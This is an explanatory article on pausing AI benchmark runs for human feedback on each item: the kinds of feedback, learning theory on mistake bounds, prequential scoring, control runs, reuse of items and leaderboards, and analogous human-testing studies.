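# Human feedback given item by item during benchmark evaluation of AI models

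## How a test changes when a person answers during it

A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks, called items, that researchers give an AI model to measure what it can do. An item might be a multiple-choice chemistry question, a bug in a program, or a request to build a small website. Usually the model works through all the items and the researchers grade its answers later. With item-by-item human feedback, the run pauses at an item until a person responds to what the model has written. The person might tell the model that it was wrong, supply the right answer, explain the mistake, or answer a question from the model. The model then has information it did not have before, so the final score no longer measures quite the same thing.

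### Scoring afterwards, and pausing

In after-the-fact scoring, the tester's program sends the model each item in turn and stores all the outputs before grading begins. If an item has one right answer, a program can compare the output with it. If many answers would be acceptable, a person or another language model grades the output using a rubric, a list of requirements that a good answer has to meet.

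In a static test, the model never receives a grade, so the order of the items makes no difference, a tester can run thousands of them at once, and another laboratory can repeat the run and compare results. Xuan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science*, argue for interactive tests, but only where interaction is part of the ability being tested, and they still want results to be comparable and repeatable. One argument against static tests is that fixed questions with fixed answers tend to end up in the training data of later models (*Interactive Benchmarks*, 2026).

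A paused evaluation is a run that stops at an item so that a person, or something standing in for a person, can respond before it continues. Several turns of conversation are not enough to make one. Xuan and colleagues call a test interactive only if what the model sees next depends on what it did earlier, and if that dependence matters for judging the model. A test qualifies if the tester sends "wrong" only after wrong answers, but not if the tester sends "Are you sure?" after every answer, because that message doesn't depend on what the model did. A model rereading its own draft is not in an interactive test either, because it receives nothing from outside.

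Pausing a test so that a person can answer departs from usual good practice. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from NAAIMES (formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes), advises evaluators to split their items into three sets: a handful for exploring, typically 70 to 80% for tuning prompts and settings, and the remaining 20 to 30% for the reported result. Evaluators should not look at the last set while they tune. In a paused run, the person deliberately gives the model information about items that count towards the score. This is fine for measuring how a model does with help, but the result will mislead readers who take it for an unaided score.

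### A fixed set of items can still pause

Interactive tests have become much more common. *What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (Wang, 2026) surveyed 14,767 papers from January 2022 to August 2026 that introduced or substantially updated a benchmark for language models, and used a language model to label the design of each. The share of papers describing an interactive test rose from 9.5% in the first eight months of 2024 to 15.4% in the same months of 2025 and 28.2% in those of 2026.

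The share of benchmarks with a fixed set of items hardly changed over the same period, going from 95.7% to 95.0%. Most interactive benchmarks also have a fixed set, including about nine in ten in 2026 (1,441 of 1,615). Wang concludes that "static" and "interactive" are not successive eras. The procedure can change while the items stay the same, so in principle a tester can take an existing benchmark and pause it for human feedback.

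*Asuka-Bench* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests website building with 50 fixed tasks. Each begins with a vague request, such as a shopping site with a product list and a cart, and the model being tested builds a first version. A second program tries out the site in a browser, a language model playing the user turns the failures into written comments, and the model being tested revises its work. Every model starts from the same 50 requests, but after the first attempt the comments can differ from one model to another.

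The survey's "interaction" label covers any feedback that depends on what the system does, whether it is a person's reply or a web page that changes after a click. Because the survey has no label for who gave the feedback, growth in this category is not evidence that more people are answering during tests. The survey does track people as graders, and their share fell from 9.8% to 4.7%. The growth in interaction itself looks real, although Wang did not measure how accurate the design labels were and checked only whether a sample of 100 papers belonged in the survey (99 did). If 5% of the interaction labels in each year were wrong in the least favourable direction, the rise from 2024 to 2026 would still be about 9 percentage points, instead of 19.

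### When the person responds

A person can give input before the model answers, after a failed attempt, or after the final answer. The same sentence serves a different purpose at each point. Most published experiments use a simulated user (a language model or a program) instead of a person.

A person can answer a question from the model before it gives its final answer, which makes sense when the item leaves out something the model needs. In the AskBench test from *When and What to Ask* (2026), a judge model decides whether each message from the tested model is a question or a final answer. If it is a question, the judge plays the user and reveals some of the missing information, which the testing program adds to the conversation. The last permitted message has to be an answer. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) gives the model a tool named "ask_human", but the replies come from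 a language model with frozen weights. It compares the question with a prepared list and returns the matching reply, or "irrelevant question" if there is no match. These replies are stiffer than free conversation but easier to reproduce.

After a failed attempt, the person responds and the model tries the same item again. Asuka-Bench works this way. Some of its checks depend on others; for example, testing whether the price changes with the selected size is pointless if the page has no product on it. When a basic check fails, the program skips whatever depends on it, and the comments mention only checks that ran and failed, so the model reads about the cause rather than a long list of its consequences. *InterFeedback* (Zhao, Pei and colleagues, 2025) used a real person for one part of the study, a single trained user who responded to four leading models of the time on 120 tasks in visual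 logic, mathematics, coding and other subjects.

Feedback given after the final answer can only help with later items, because the current item has already been scored. *StreamBench* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2024) applies this pattern to existing datasets, with the system answering an item, receiving feedback and updating before the next item. The feedback comes from the datasets' own checks, such as running the code or comparing the answer with the reference, and not from people. The order of the items matters because feedback on an early mistake can help with more items than feedback on a late one. Wu and colleagues therefore published the shuffled order they used and repeated their experiments with five different shuffles.

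### What the person can supply

Suppose the item is "Name the founding members of the European Union", and the model lists Belgium, France, Italy, the Netherlands, West Germany and Spain. The person has several ways to respond:

- A verdict tells the model only whether it was right. "Wrong."
- The right answer replaces the model's own. "Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany."
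- A critique tells the model what is wrong or how to mend it. "Spain does not belong on the list: it joined in 1986."
- A hint points towards the answer without giving it. "The one you have missed is the smallest of the six."
- With a direct edit, the person changes the model's text, here by striking out "Spain" and writing "Luxembourg".
- A reply to a question comes only if the model asks. It might have asked whether the item meant the six states of 1951 or the twelve that signed the Maastricht treaty in 1992, and the person would reply: "The six."

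Studies often mix these kinds of feedback. In the part of their study with a human user, Zhao and colleagues asked for a short description leading towards the answer after the first failure, a fuller explanation after the second, and the answer itself with a detailed explanation after the third. They stopped there because most of their questions had four options. A model that has failed with three options can pick the fourth without understanding anything, so even feedback that says only whether an answer is right gives away part of the answer if the model can try again.

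Wu and colleagues used only verdicts because writing out the right code or the full answer for every item is expensive, while many chat products already have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Using one kind of feedback throughout also makes scores easier to compare. *Benchmarking Code Improvement with Progressive, Adaptive, and Interactive Feedback* (2026) warns that if one model gets a vague complaint and another gets the exact line to change, the benchmark is partly measuring the feedback.

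### Where the effect can last

A response can leave its mark in three places: the context, the memory and the weights. StreamBench's notation shows how they fit together. The model's answer ŷ to an item x is

ŷ = f( p(x, r(M)) | θ )

Here M is the memory, r selects the parts of it that seem relevant, p combines those parts with the item into the text that the model reads, and θ is the weights, the numbers set during training. The feedback comes after the answer, and a tester may use it to change p, r, M or θ. In their experiments, Wu and colleagues changed only the prompt and the memory. They left the weights alone because updating them takes far more computation.

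The context is the text that a model reads when it produces an answer. For a second attempt, it usually includes the item, the first attempt and the person's response. This text does not carry over automatically between requests. OpenAI describes each request to its models as "independent and stateless", so developers who want a conversation have to resend the earlier messages or have OpenAI's servers do it for them. Even when its servers do this, OpenAI charges for all the earlier text as new input. Developers using Anthropic's models always send the full history, according to Anthropic's *working with messages*. If a tester leaves the feedback out of the next request, the model does not receive it.

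Memory is text that someone saves outside the model and puts back into its context on later items. It can be as simple as a list of the last few questions, answers and verdicts. In Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the model outputs a request to read or write a file, and the developer's application carries it out on its own storage. One listed use is applying lessons from past feedback to new tasks, and deleting the file removes the lesson.

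A model's weights change only when someone runs a training step. Even detailed feedback from a person during a test does not change them, though it may make the model's next answers much better. The provider may not train on the conversation later either. OpenAI, for example, states that it does not train on data sent through its API without the customer's explicit consent.

### Three items, step by step

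Here is an invented run with three short items, a person who responds, and a testing program that can save one note at a time to memory. The memory starts empty.

In the first item, parking costs £5 per hour or part of an hour, and the model must work out the cost of a stay of 3 hours 10 minutes. The model's final answer is £15.83, which is wrong. The person responds, "It is £20. A started hour counts as a whole one." The testing program saves the note "'Or part of' means round up to the next whole unit."

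In item 2, a courier charges £4 per kilogram or part of a kilogram, and the model has to work out the cost of sending two 1.5 kg parcels. The model asks whether the courier weighs them together or separately, and the person replies that they are weighed separately. Each parcel then counts as 2 kg, so the model correctly answers £16. If the parcels were weighed together, the correct answer would be £12. The testing program does not save the person's reply.

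In item 3, a hall costs £30 per hour or part of an hour, and members pay half. The model must work out what a member pays for 2 hours 20 minutes. It rounds up to three hours but leaves out the discount, and answers £90. The person replies "Wrong" and allows another try. The model then answers £45, which is right.

| What the model is about to write | What it has in its context |
|---|---|
| Answer to item 1 | Item 1 |
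| Question about item 2 | Item 2 and the saved note |
| Answer to item 2 | Item 2, the saved note, its question and the reply "Separately" |
| First attempt at item 3 | Item 3 and the saved note |
| Second attempt at item 3 | Item 3, the saved note, the answer £90 and the verdict "Wrong" |

The explanation on item 1 came too late to help with that item, but it was available for items 2 and 3. The reply on item 2 helped once and then was no longer available. The verdict on item 3 did not mention the discount, so the model had to find its own mistake.

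The model ends with two of the three items right. A tester who counted only first answers would give it one, and the model gave that answer after the person had replied to an earlier item. If the tester clears the memory and runs the items again the next day, the model starts item 1 with the same context as before and may well answer £15.83 again. If the note stays in memory, the model is more likely to reach £20, even though its weights are the same.

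## Theory: how much each kind of answer can teach

In the three-item run, the note about rounding up helped with later items because they all charged for part of a unit. Learning theorists have proved limits on how many mistakes a learner makes before feedback teaches it a rule like this. Their learner is a mathematical procedure rather than a language model, and its feedback comes from the definition of the problem rather than from a person. The proofs still explain why some responses teach far more than others.

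### Predict, find out, predict again

The basic model comes from *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (Littlestone, 1988). The learner sees an item, answers 0 or 1, and finds out whether it was right before the next item arrives. One fixed rule determines every right answer. There is no separate training phase, so every mistake counts. Littlestone judged a learner by the most mistakes it could make on any sequence of items.

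Suppose the learner has a finite list of N candidate rules, including the true one. For each item, the halving algorithm chooses the answer given by the majority of the remaining rules. After the feedback, it removes every rule that gave the wrong answer. Each mistake removes at least half the remaining rules, because the majority was wrong. The true rule is never removed, so after m mistakes at least one rule and at most N/2^m rules remain. Therefore, m can be no larger than log₂ N.

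With 64 rules, the algorithm makes at most six mistakes, whether the test has 20 items or 20,000. Each mistake at least halves the list, so after six only the true rule remains. The number can be much lower. If each of the 64 rules answers 1 on a different single item and 0 on everything else, the algorithm makes at most one mistake.

The bound limits the number of mistakes but not when they happen. On a ten-item benchmark, a model that made six mistakes would lose most of the score.

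The same limit holds for multiple-choice items if the learner sees the right answer each time. The learner picks the most common answer among the remaining rules. If that answer is wrong, the right answer was no more common, so at most half the rules gave it, and the learner keeps only those.

### What a bare verdict costs

The verdict "wrong" reveals the right answer when a question has two possible answers, but leaves three possibilities when it has four. Theorists call verdict-only feedback "bandit feedback", after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit", because a gambler sees only what the chosen machine pays, not what the others would have paid.

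Take one item with four equally likely options. Seeing the right answer provides log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information. A guess has a one in four chance of being right. The verdict "right" then provides the full 2 bits, but "wrong" provides only log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits. On average, the verdict is worth

¼ × 2 + ¾ × 0.415 ≈ 0.81 bits.

With 100 equally likely options, the right answer gives 6.64 bits of information and a right-or-wrong verdict gives 0.08. The gap is smaller when the model assigns most of the probability to one option. If it assigns 90% to one of four options and splits the rest equally, the right answer gives 0.63 bits and the verdict 0.47.

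The loss adds up over a series of items. In the earlier example of 64 rules, now with four possible answers and only verdicts, at least a quarter of the remaining rules give the most popular answer, and "wrong" removes only those rules. At worst, the list shrinks from 64 to 48, 36, 27, 20, 15, 11, 8, 6, 4, 3, 2 and 1, so the learner could make 12 mistakes instead of six.

Theorists compare the best mistake limit a learner can guarantee when told only whether each answer was right with the best limit when told the correct answer. For k possible answers, Daniely and Halbertal (2013) proved in *The price of bandit information in multiclass online classification* that right-or-wrong verdicts raise the limit by a factor of at most 8·k·log k. Later work lowered this factor to about k ln k for learners that don't guess at random, or roughly 460 for 100 possible answers. Geneson (2021), in *A note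 on the price of bandit feedback for mistake-bounded online learning*, repaired a faulty proof that some sets of rules reach this factor.

Guessing at random helps because an opponent choosing the hardest items can't predict the guess. Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues (2024), in *Bandit-Feedback Online Multiclass Classification*, showed that the factor then falls to the order of k, and that no learner can do better on every set of rules. These figures describe worst cases, so a learner may lose much less on an ordinary benchmark. For example, Geneson notes that if a learner never needs more than one mistake when it sees the right answers, it needs at most k − 1 when it sees only verdicts.

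### When many answers are acceptable

A request for a program or a paragraph has an enormous number of possible answers, many of which may be good. For such items, *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David, 2026) considers a learner that sees one acceptable answer, one that also gets a verdict on its own answer, and one that sees every acceptable answer. It leaves out feedback that consists only of a verdict because such feedback is "very weak", and a learner may have to fail on the same item again and again.

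One acceptable answer is surprisingly useful, even if the learner never finds out whether its own was acceptable. A weighting scheme of the kind used in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) shows why. Suppose there are 64 candidate rules for what counts as acceptable, each with a weight of 1:

1. The learner gives the answer with the most weight behind it, adding up the rules that would accept it.
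2. It then sees an acceptable answer and drops every rule that would have rejected that answer.
3. Among the rules that remain, it doubles the weight of those that would have rejected its own answer.

The total weight never grows. The learner's answer had at least as much support as the one it was shown, so step 2 removes at least as much weight as step 3 adds. Whenever the learner gives an unacceptable answer, the weight of the true rule doubles. That weight can't exceed the total of 64, so the learner can make at most six mistakes, as in the halving example. This limit doesn't depend on the number of possible answers. So for open-ended items, a person who can write only one thing should usually write a good answer instead of "wrong".

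This changes if no rule on the list fits perfectly. Pour and colleagues measure regret, defined as the learner's mistakes minus the number of items on which the best single rule gets the set of acceptable answers wrong. If the learner sees one acceptable answer per item and no verdict, regret can grow in proportion to the number of items, even with only three candidate rules. If the learner also gets a verdict, regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of items, up to a logarithmic factor. If the learner sees the full set of acceptable answers, regret stays below a constant in some cases, including the one with three rules. Adding a verdict to an example answer is therefore useful, even though the learner can learn little from a verdict alone.

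### When words beat a score

Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (first circulated as *Provably Learning from Language Feedback*), worked out when a critique teaches more than a score, and by how much. Their learner gives an answer and receives feedback in words. The answer also has a score, which the learner never sees. A hypothesis is a text description of the problem that settles both how good each answer is and what feedback it would get. The theory rests on three assumptions:

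- The true hypothesis is among the candidates, and the learner can work out from any hypothesis how good an answer would be.
- The learner has a "hypothesis verifier", which gives a penalty of 0 if a hypothesis is consistent with the feedback and a penalty of up to 1 if it isn't.
- The feedback is unbiased, meaning that on average no other hypothesis fits it better than the true one.

In one example, a coin lands heads with probability 0, 0.1 or 0.5. If the learner guesses heads and the feedback is "match", the verifier rules out 0 and keeps the other two. It only rules out hypotheses and never certifies one as true.

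The transfer eluder dimension measures how difficult it is to learn from feedback. A new answer is independent of the answers already tried if two hypotheses can give it scores that differ by more than a small amount ε, even though one hypothesis explains the feedback that the other would have produced on the earlier answers with a total excess penalty of at most ε². The dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which every answer is independent of those before it. When the dimension is small, feedback on a few answers is enough to determine how good all the others are.

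Xu and colleagues apply this to a mathematics problem with a hidden solution of L steps, where each step is one of S possibilities. The last column of the table uses S = 10 and L = 5 and ignores constant factors.

| Feedback | Difficulty grows with | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Whether all the steps are right | S^L | 100,000 |
| Which step is the first wrong one | S × L | 50 |
| How to correct the first wrong step | L | 5 |
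| All the correct steps | Constant | 1 |

A learner told only whether its answer is right or wrong has to search through whole solutions. If the feedback also locates the first mistake, the learner can fix one step at a time, but it still has to guess the correct step unless it is given a correction. Some training methods discard this detail by reducing a written judgement to a single number, which is the far end of what *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as a compression spectrum.

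Feedback in words does not always help, and if the text is random, the dimension is infinite. Xu and colleagues prove that feedback in words is no harder to learn from than a score if the verifier can distinguish between hypotheses at least as well as the scores could. "Nice try" would fail this condition if the person writes it under both good and bad answers. The dimension can also be infinite for an easy problem, such as when the feedback states the best answer but gives no information about how good the others are, even though the learner then needs only one try.

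*Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (Li, Jiang and Li, 2026) treats a critique as naming a missed requirement, such as "I wanted something from the 90s" in reply to a film recommendation. Suppose a user has K hidden requirements out of H candidates. If a learner can tell only whether feedback contradicts its current guess, the number of candidates it has to test grows with H. If it can identify a missing requirement from the feedback with probability p, the number grows with K/p instead. With 1,000 candidates, four requirements and p = 0.5, that is 8 instead of 1,000, leaving out logarithmic factors. The proof of the K/p result assumes that the learner sometimes misses a requirement but never reads a false one into the feedback.

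### Feedback carries over only if items share something

All these results depend on a connection between items. Consider six unrelated yes-or-no questions, such as whether a certain chemical is toxic and whether a certain king had a brother. There are 2⁶ = 64 possible sets of answers, the same number of candidates as in the halving example, so the bound is again six mistakes. With only six items, the learner could get every one wrong and still be within that bound. The answer to the first question removes 32 of the 64 candidates, but the remaining 32 are split evenly between yes and no on the second question, so the learner is no better prepared for it than before.

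In the halving example, the 64 rules could cover any number of items, and striking out a rule on one item changed the vote on others. Feedback carries over only if the items have something in common. This can be a rule of the subject, such as how to charge for part of an hour, or a format or marking convention, such as the grader accepting "£20.00" but not "20". Learning a convention can raise the score on every later item without making the model better at the subject. The experiments on later items test whether language models pick up such regularities.

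A second attempt at the same item meets the condition automatically, because the question and the right answer haven't changed. In that case, even feedback on an isolated fact can help.

Saved feedback can also do harm if the items look more alike than they are. A note to round up is right for a car park that charges for each started hour, but not for one that charges by the minute. In the theory's terms, "always round up" was never the true rule, and the learner should have kept one that depends on the wording of the charge.

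### How language models differ from the theory's learner

A language model has no explicit list of rules to strike out. In HELiX, the practical method from Xu and colleagues, a model writes several hypotheses that fit the feedback so far, proposes an answer for each, and scores every answer under every hypothesis. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, this worked better than asking for one line of reasoning and one answer on Battleship and Minesweeper, where the game environment gave the feedback. The model may not write the true hypothesis, and Xu and colleagues say the evidence on how well models propose hypotheses is mixed. In *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (2026), the learner adds candidate rules gradually, and the guarantee allows for a mistake on every item before the true rule is added.

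Not having a list of possible rules can also help a model. The halving algorithm gives all 64 rules an equal vote, but a trained model has already seen many price lists and may apply the right rule after one hint or none. The bounds therefore don't predict how many mistakes a particular model will make.

The learner in the theory uses all the feedback it has received, but a language model may repeat a mistake even when the correction is in its context. If nothing carries over between items, no mistake bound applies. Xu and colleagues also point out that asking a model for its next answer with the history in its context amounts to acting on one hypothesis that fits that history. The model may never try an answer that would show which hypothesis is true, and they conjecture that this approach has no general guarantee.

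People who give feedback make mistakes. If a person marks a right answer wrong, the halving algorithm deletes the true rule and can't get it back. Lowering a rule's weight instead of deleting it avoids this, but the guarantee is weaker. Filmus and colleagues proved that if verdicts contradict the best rule r times, a learner that guesses at random may make on the order of k × (M + r) mistakes, where M is the limit for a learner that doesn't guess at random and sees right answers. Each wrong verdict can therefore cause about k further mistakes. When the people supplying example answers are fallible, *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* gives a bound on regret that grows with the square root of the number of items, instead of a fixed limit on mistakes.

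Li and colleagues deal with misread critiques by treating a requirement named in a critique as a proposal. Their method tries several answers that satisfy the requirement and adopts it only if none of the feedback contradicts it. Language models have no such safeguard built in. According to *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, models trained on critiques may learn to follow even incorrect ones.

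## Measurement: how to tell whether the model learned or was only helped

The mistake bounds count the answer a learner gives before finding out whether it was right. A paused benchmark run often counts the model's final answer, given after one or more rounds of feedback. That score combines what the model could do alone, what the person told it about the current item, and what it carried over from earlier items.

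Help with the current item can account for the whole score. A model that guesses at random on four-option questions and never repeats a rejected option has about 25% right after one attempt and 100% after four. On a new set of questions, it starts again at about 25%.

Carry-over is harder to spot because it also improves first answers. If a model gets item 40 right on the first attempt, the reason may be its training or a note from item 12. So the tester has to record first answers separately and also do a run in which nothing carries over.

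### Score the answer, then reveal

In *Present Position and Potential Developments*, the statistician A. P. Dawid (1984) set out an approach he called "prequential", a blend of "predictive" and "sequential". The tutorial *Prequential Analysis* explains that this approach compares each forecast with the outcome that follows, and that no observation contributes to its own forecast. This prevents a forecasting method from scoring well just because it already had the answer.

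Machine-learning researchers use the same procedure for data streams, where examples arrive one after another, and often call it "test-then-train". *Reactive Soft Prototype Computing for Concept Drift Streams* (2020) gives the running accuracy after t items as

A(t) = (1/t) × Σ 1( hᵢ₋₁(xᵢ) = yᵢ ), summed over i = 1 to t

Here xᵢ is an item, yᵢ is its right answer, and 1(…) equals 1 if the two sides match and 0 if they don't. The system that answers item i is hᵢ₋₁, which has had feedback on only the first i − 1 items. For a language model that keeps notes, hᵢ₋₁ is the unchanged weights plus the memory as it stood before item i.

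In the earlier run with the car park, the courier and the hall, the model's first final answers were wrong, right and wrong, so the running accuracy goes from 0 to 1/2 to 1/3. The courier answer counts as right even though a person had just answered the model's question. Prequential scoring excludes feedback given after an answer, but not help given before it. To measure the effect of that help, the tester also has to run the item with no reply available.

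When a model can retry an item, the retry needs its own score in addition to the score for the first attempt. *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (2021) describes streams in which the right answer arrives late and the system may revise its prediction while it waits. In that setting, evaluators can score the initial and final predictions separately.

A running average counts early mistakes as heavily as recent ones. Haug et al. (2022) note in *Standardized Evaluation of Machine Learning Methods for Evolving Data Streams* that it therefore gives a more pessimistic estimate than a periodic holdout, which tests the system at intervals on a separate set of items. One remedy is a sliding window, such as the average over the last 50 items. Another is a fading factor, which gives older results less weight. With a factor of 0.98 per item, a result from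 50 items ago counts for about 36% as much as the latest one. Gama, Sebastião and Rodrigues (2012) defend forgetting older results as the way to get reliable estimates in *On evaluating stream learning algorithms*.

Testers can also group items into blocks. In *Adaptation Strategies for Automated Machine Learning on Evolving Data* (2020), the system answers a block of examples before it updates on them. In a paused run, the model can update after every item and testers can still report results by block, which makes a rise or fall easier to see.

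### A worked example with 200 items

Suppose a model answers 200 items twice, once with nothing carried over from one item to the next and once with a person's feedback saved to memory after each answer. The table counts first answers only, and the figures are invented.

| Items | Right, no feedback | Right, with feedback | Running average with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | 30 (60%) | 30 (60%) | 60% |
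| 51–100 | 30 (60%) | 32 (64%) | 62% |
| 101–150 | 30 (60%) | 34 (68%) | 64% |
| 151–200 | 30 (60%) | 35 (70%) | 65.5% |

The overall score of 65.5% overstates the model's accuracy at the start of the test and understates it at the end. The score also depends on the length of the test. If the tester had stopped after 100 items, it would have been 62%. If the model had answered another 200 items with 70% accuracy, it would have been about 68%.

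The no-feedback column has to show the score for each quarter as well as the total. If those scores had also risen from 60% to 70%, the simplest explanation would be that the later items were easier.

Next, the tester takes a set of held-out items, gives no feedback on them and stops the model from adding to its memory. The model scores 70% with its memory kept and 60% with its memory wiped. The gain therefore comes from the saved notes, not the weights. If the model had still scored 70% after the wipe, perhaps the held-out items were easier, the tester had failed to clear an old conversation, or someone had trained the model.

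The held-out result does not show whether the model learned a rule of the subject from the notes or only a marking convention. A second held-out set, marked under a different convention, would help separate the two.

All these percentages are less certain than they look. A score of 70% on 50 items has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 50), or about 6.5 percentage points, so a rough 95% range is 57% to 83%. The ten-point rise from the first quarter to the last has a standard error of about 9.5 points, so chance alone could easily produce it. If each condition used separate items, a tester would need about 180 items per condition for a difference between 60% and 70% to reach two standard errors.

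Using the same items in both conditions usually makes a difference easier to detect. In *The Ladder*, a paper on machine-learning competitions, Blum and Hardt (2015) prefer a paired test for comparing two entries, because an item-by-item comparison makes entries easier to tell apart when they tend to fail on the same items. In the example, the feedback run has 11 more right answers than the no-feedback run. If it gained 21 items and lost 10, the difference is about two standard errors. If it gained 61 and lost 50, the same difference is only about one standard error.

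Even the paired calculation treats the items as independent, which they aren't once feedback carries over from one to the next. One misleading note on item 5 can make a dozen later answers wrong. In that respect a run of 200 items is a single observation, so the tester has to repeat the whole run to find out how much the result varies.

### Which runs to compare

Feedback adds text to the context, shows the model how the grader writes, may allow another attempt, and sometimes contains the answer. Each comparison run removes some of these effects.

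| Run | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|
| No feedback | The model could already do the items, or the later items were easier |
| Uninformative feedback, such as "Answer received" every time | The gain came from extra text or extra attempts |
| Shuffled feedback, in which each response belongs to another item | The gain came from the general style or format of the responses |
| Verdict only | "Right" or "wrong" was enough, and the explanations added nothing |
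| True feedback | Nothing by itself; this is the run under test |
| Several item orders | The gain depended on a lucky sequence |
| Held-out items | The gain was confined to the items that received feedback |

All the runs need the same model version, settings and number of attempts. If the tester offers a second attempt only after a wrong answer, the offer itself reveals that the answer was wrong, however the message is worded. In the uninformative run, the model should therefore get a second attempt on every item.

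Shuffling feedback removes information, but it can also lower the model's score by introducing false verdicts. If a model gets 60% of items right and the tester shuffles the verdicts, only about 52% of them will be true (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). The model may then score lower than it would with no feedback, and a tester who compared true feedback only with shuffled feedback would overstate the benefit. The uninformative run avoids this problem because it contains no false statements.

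Item order also matters in tests for people. *Modeling Multiple Item Context Effects With Generalized Linear Mixed Models* describes item position effects, in which measures such as an item's difficulty change systematically with its place in the test. When feedback carries over to later items, order can affect results in a second way, and StreamBench's five shuffles were a check on this. The tester should use the same set of orders in every condition so that effects of order aren't mistaken for effects of feedback.

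A tester who can't run the full set should keep the runs with no feedback, uninformative feedback and true feedback. Comparing them shows whether there was a gain and whether it depended on the content of the feedback. Verdict-only feedback is the next most useful addition, and for items with one right answer a program can supply it from the answer key.

### Used-up items and reused tests

Once the right answer to an item is in a model's context or memory, another score on that item mostly measures whether the model can find and copy the answer. Wiping both makes the item usable again, provided that nobody has trained the model on the transcript in the meantime. The system's developers may also use what they remember from the critiques to rewrite its instructions, and wiping the model's memory doesn't undo those changes.

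*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) calls for researchers to publish individual items, responses and test conditions, and envisions shared records of how people have used each item. Its archive, OpenEval, holds more than 10.7 million responses to over 160,000 items and stores the original item separately from the input the model received. In a paused run, that input would include any saved notes and replies, so a later reader could see which answers had help. An earlier version of the paper, *Position* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), notes that when makers of tests for humans reuse items, they routinely watch for shifts in the items' statistics, which can be a sign that the answers have leaked.

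A system can also fit itself to a test without receiving a verdict on any single item. Blum and Hardt studied competitions on Kaggle, a website where teams submit predictions for a set of examples with hidden labels and get back a total score. They describe an attack that works when each label is 0 or 1:

1. Submit many lists of random guesses.
2. Keep the lists that score better than half.
3. For each example, take the majority vote of the lists that remain.

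Each list that beats 50% does so by luck, but it still matches slightly more than half of the hidden labels, and the vote combines these small advantages. On 4,000 labels, 400 random lists would be enough to reach roughly 57%, though the same method still scores 50% on new examples. In general, the false gain grows with √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of examples.

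A run that pauses for a verdict on each item reveals far more about the answers than a total score does. A total score on 4,000 yes-or-no items has 4,001 possible values, so it provides at most 12 bits of information. The item verdicts provide up to 4,000 bits, and a system that saved them would have the complete answer key after one pass.

Blum and Hardt's Ladder method limits what a total score reveals. The leaderboard publishes a new score only if the submission beats the team's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. On an ordinary leaderboard, the worst-case error can grow with the square root of the number of submissions, so going from 100 to 10,000 submissions multiplies it by ten. Blum and Hardt proved a limit on the Ladder's error that rises by only about 26% over the same range. Teams with several accounts weaken this protection. *Toward a Better Understanding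 of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the number of test examples needed to keep the error within a given limit grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

Ordinary use of a leaderboard may do much less damage than a deliberate attack can. Blum and Hardt reanalysed a Kaggle contest on photo quality with 200 teams and 1,785 valid submissions. The public leaderboard used 3,600 examples, and Kaggle kept another 8,400 for the final ranking. If the teams had fitted the public examples, they should have done better on those than on the others. The top 50 submissions did slightly worse on them, by an amount within the normal variation between random splits. Blum and Hardt suggest that reuse is sometimes harmless because people who check only whether a new version clearly beats their old one are in effect following the Ladder's rule.

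That result comes from one contest whose teams saw only total scores, so it offers little reassurance about a run in which a person explains individual mistakes. The Ladder can't help there either, because it withholds information that a paused run is meant to provide. The tester needs items that never receive feedback, like Kaggle's 8,400, and has to avoid retesting on them after every adjustment.

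### When people get feedback during a test

Examiners have tried a similar design with human examinees. Attali and Powers (2010), in *Immediate Feedback and Opportunity to Revise Answers to Open-Ended Questions*, studied tests in which people learn at once how they did and can then revise their answers. Two related reports from ETS, the American testing organisation, describe experiments with people who had registered for the GRE, a set of exams for graduate-school applicants. In the first of these experiments, a computer program gave the feedback.

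*Effect of Immediate Feedback and Revision on Psychometric Properties* (Attali and Powers, 2008) describes that experiment. Candidates in biology and psychology wrote answers of one to three sentences. The program graded each answer, told the candidate whether it was correct and let them revise it. Many candidates corrected their mistakes, so revised scores were higher. The revised scores were also more reliable, meaning that they measured differences between candidates more consistently. They correlated with scores on the regular GRE subject tests about as strongly as the scores for first answers did.

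The other experiment, described by Attali, Powers and Hawthorn in *Effect of Immediate Feedback and Revision on Psychometric Properties of Open-Ended Sentence-Completion Items*, used sentences with missing words. It gave feedback on half the items, with up to two chances to revise. Here the revised scores were more reliable and also correlated better with GRE verbal scores. The report discusses using them to measure a person's potential for future learning.

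A score that includes help can be a good way to compare examinees, even though it is higher than their unaided score. Perhaps a second attempt separates people who nearly had the answer from people who had no idea. The same could hold for models, but these experiments can't establish that. Every examinee got feedback from the same source under the same rules, which is harder to arrange when a person responds to several models. The reports are also about revising the current answer, and a higher revised score doesn't show that the examinee will do better on the next item.

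### How test theory handles learning

The simplest model in modern test theory, the Rasch model, relates the probability P of a right answer to a person's ability θ and an item's difficulty β:

log( P / (1 − P) ) = θ − β

P is 50% when ability equals difficulty and 73% when ability is one unit higher. The usual form of the model treats θ as fixed for the whole test. It also relies on local independence, which *Mokken scale analysis of mental health and well-being questionnaire item responses* defines as the assumption that a person's response to one item does not influence their response to another. Learning during the test can break this assumption.

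Lozano and Revuelta (2021), in *A Bayesian Generalized Explanatory Item Response Model to Account for Learning*, warn that ignoring such dependence leads to wrong estimates and wrong standard errors. The models they discuss break each item into the operations it requires and let an operation become easier with practice. For items that all use one operation once, such as rounding up to the next whole unit, their general model reduces to

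log( P / (1 − P) ) = θ − (α − δc − γw)

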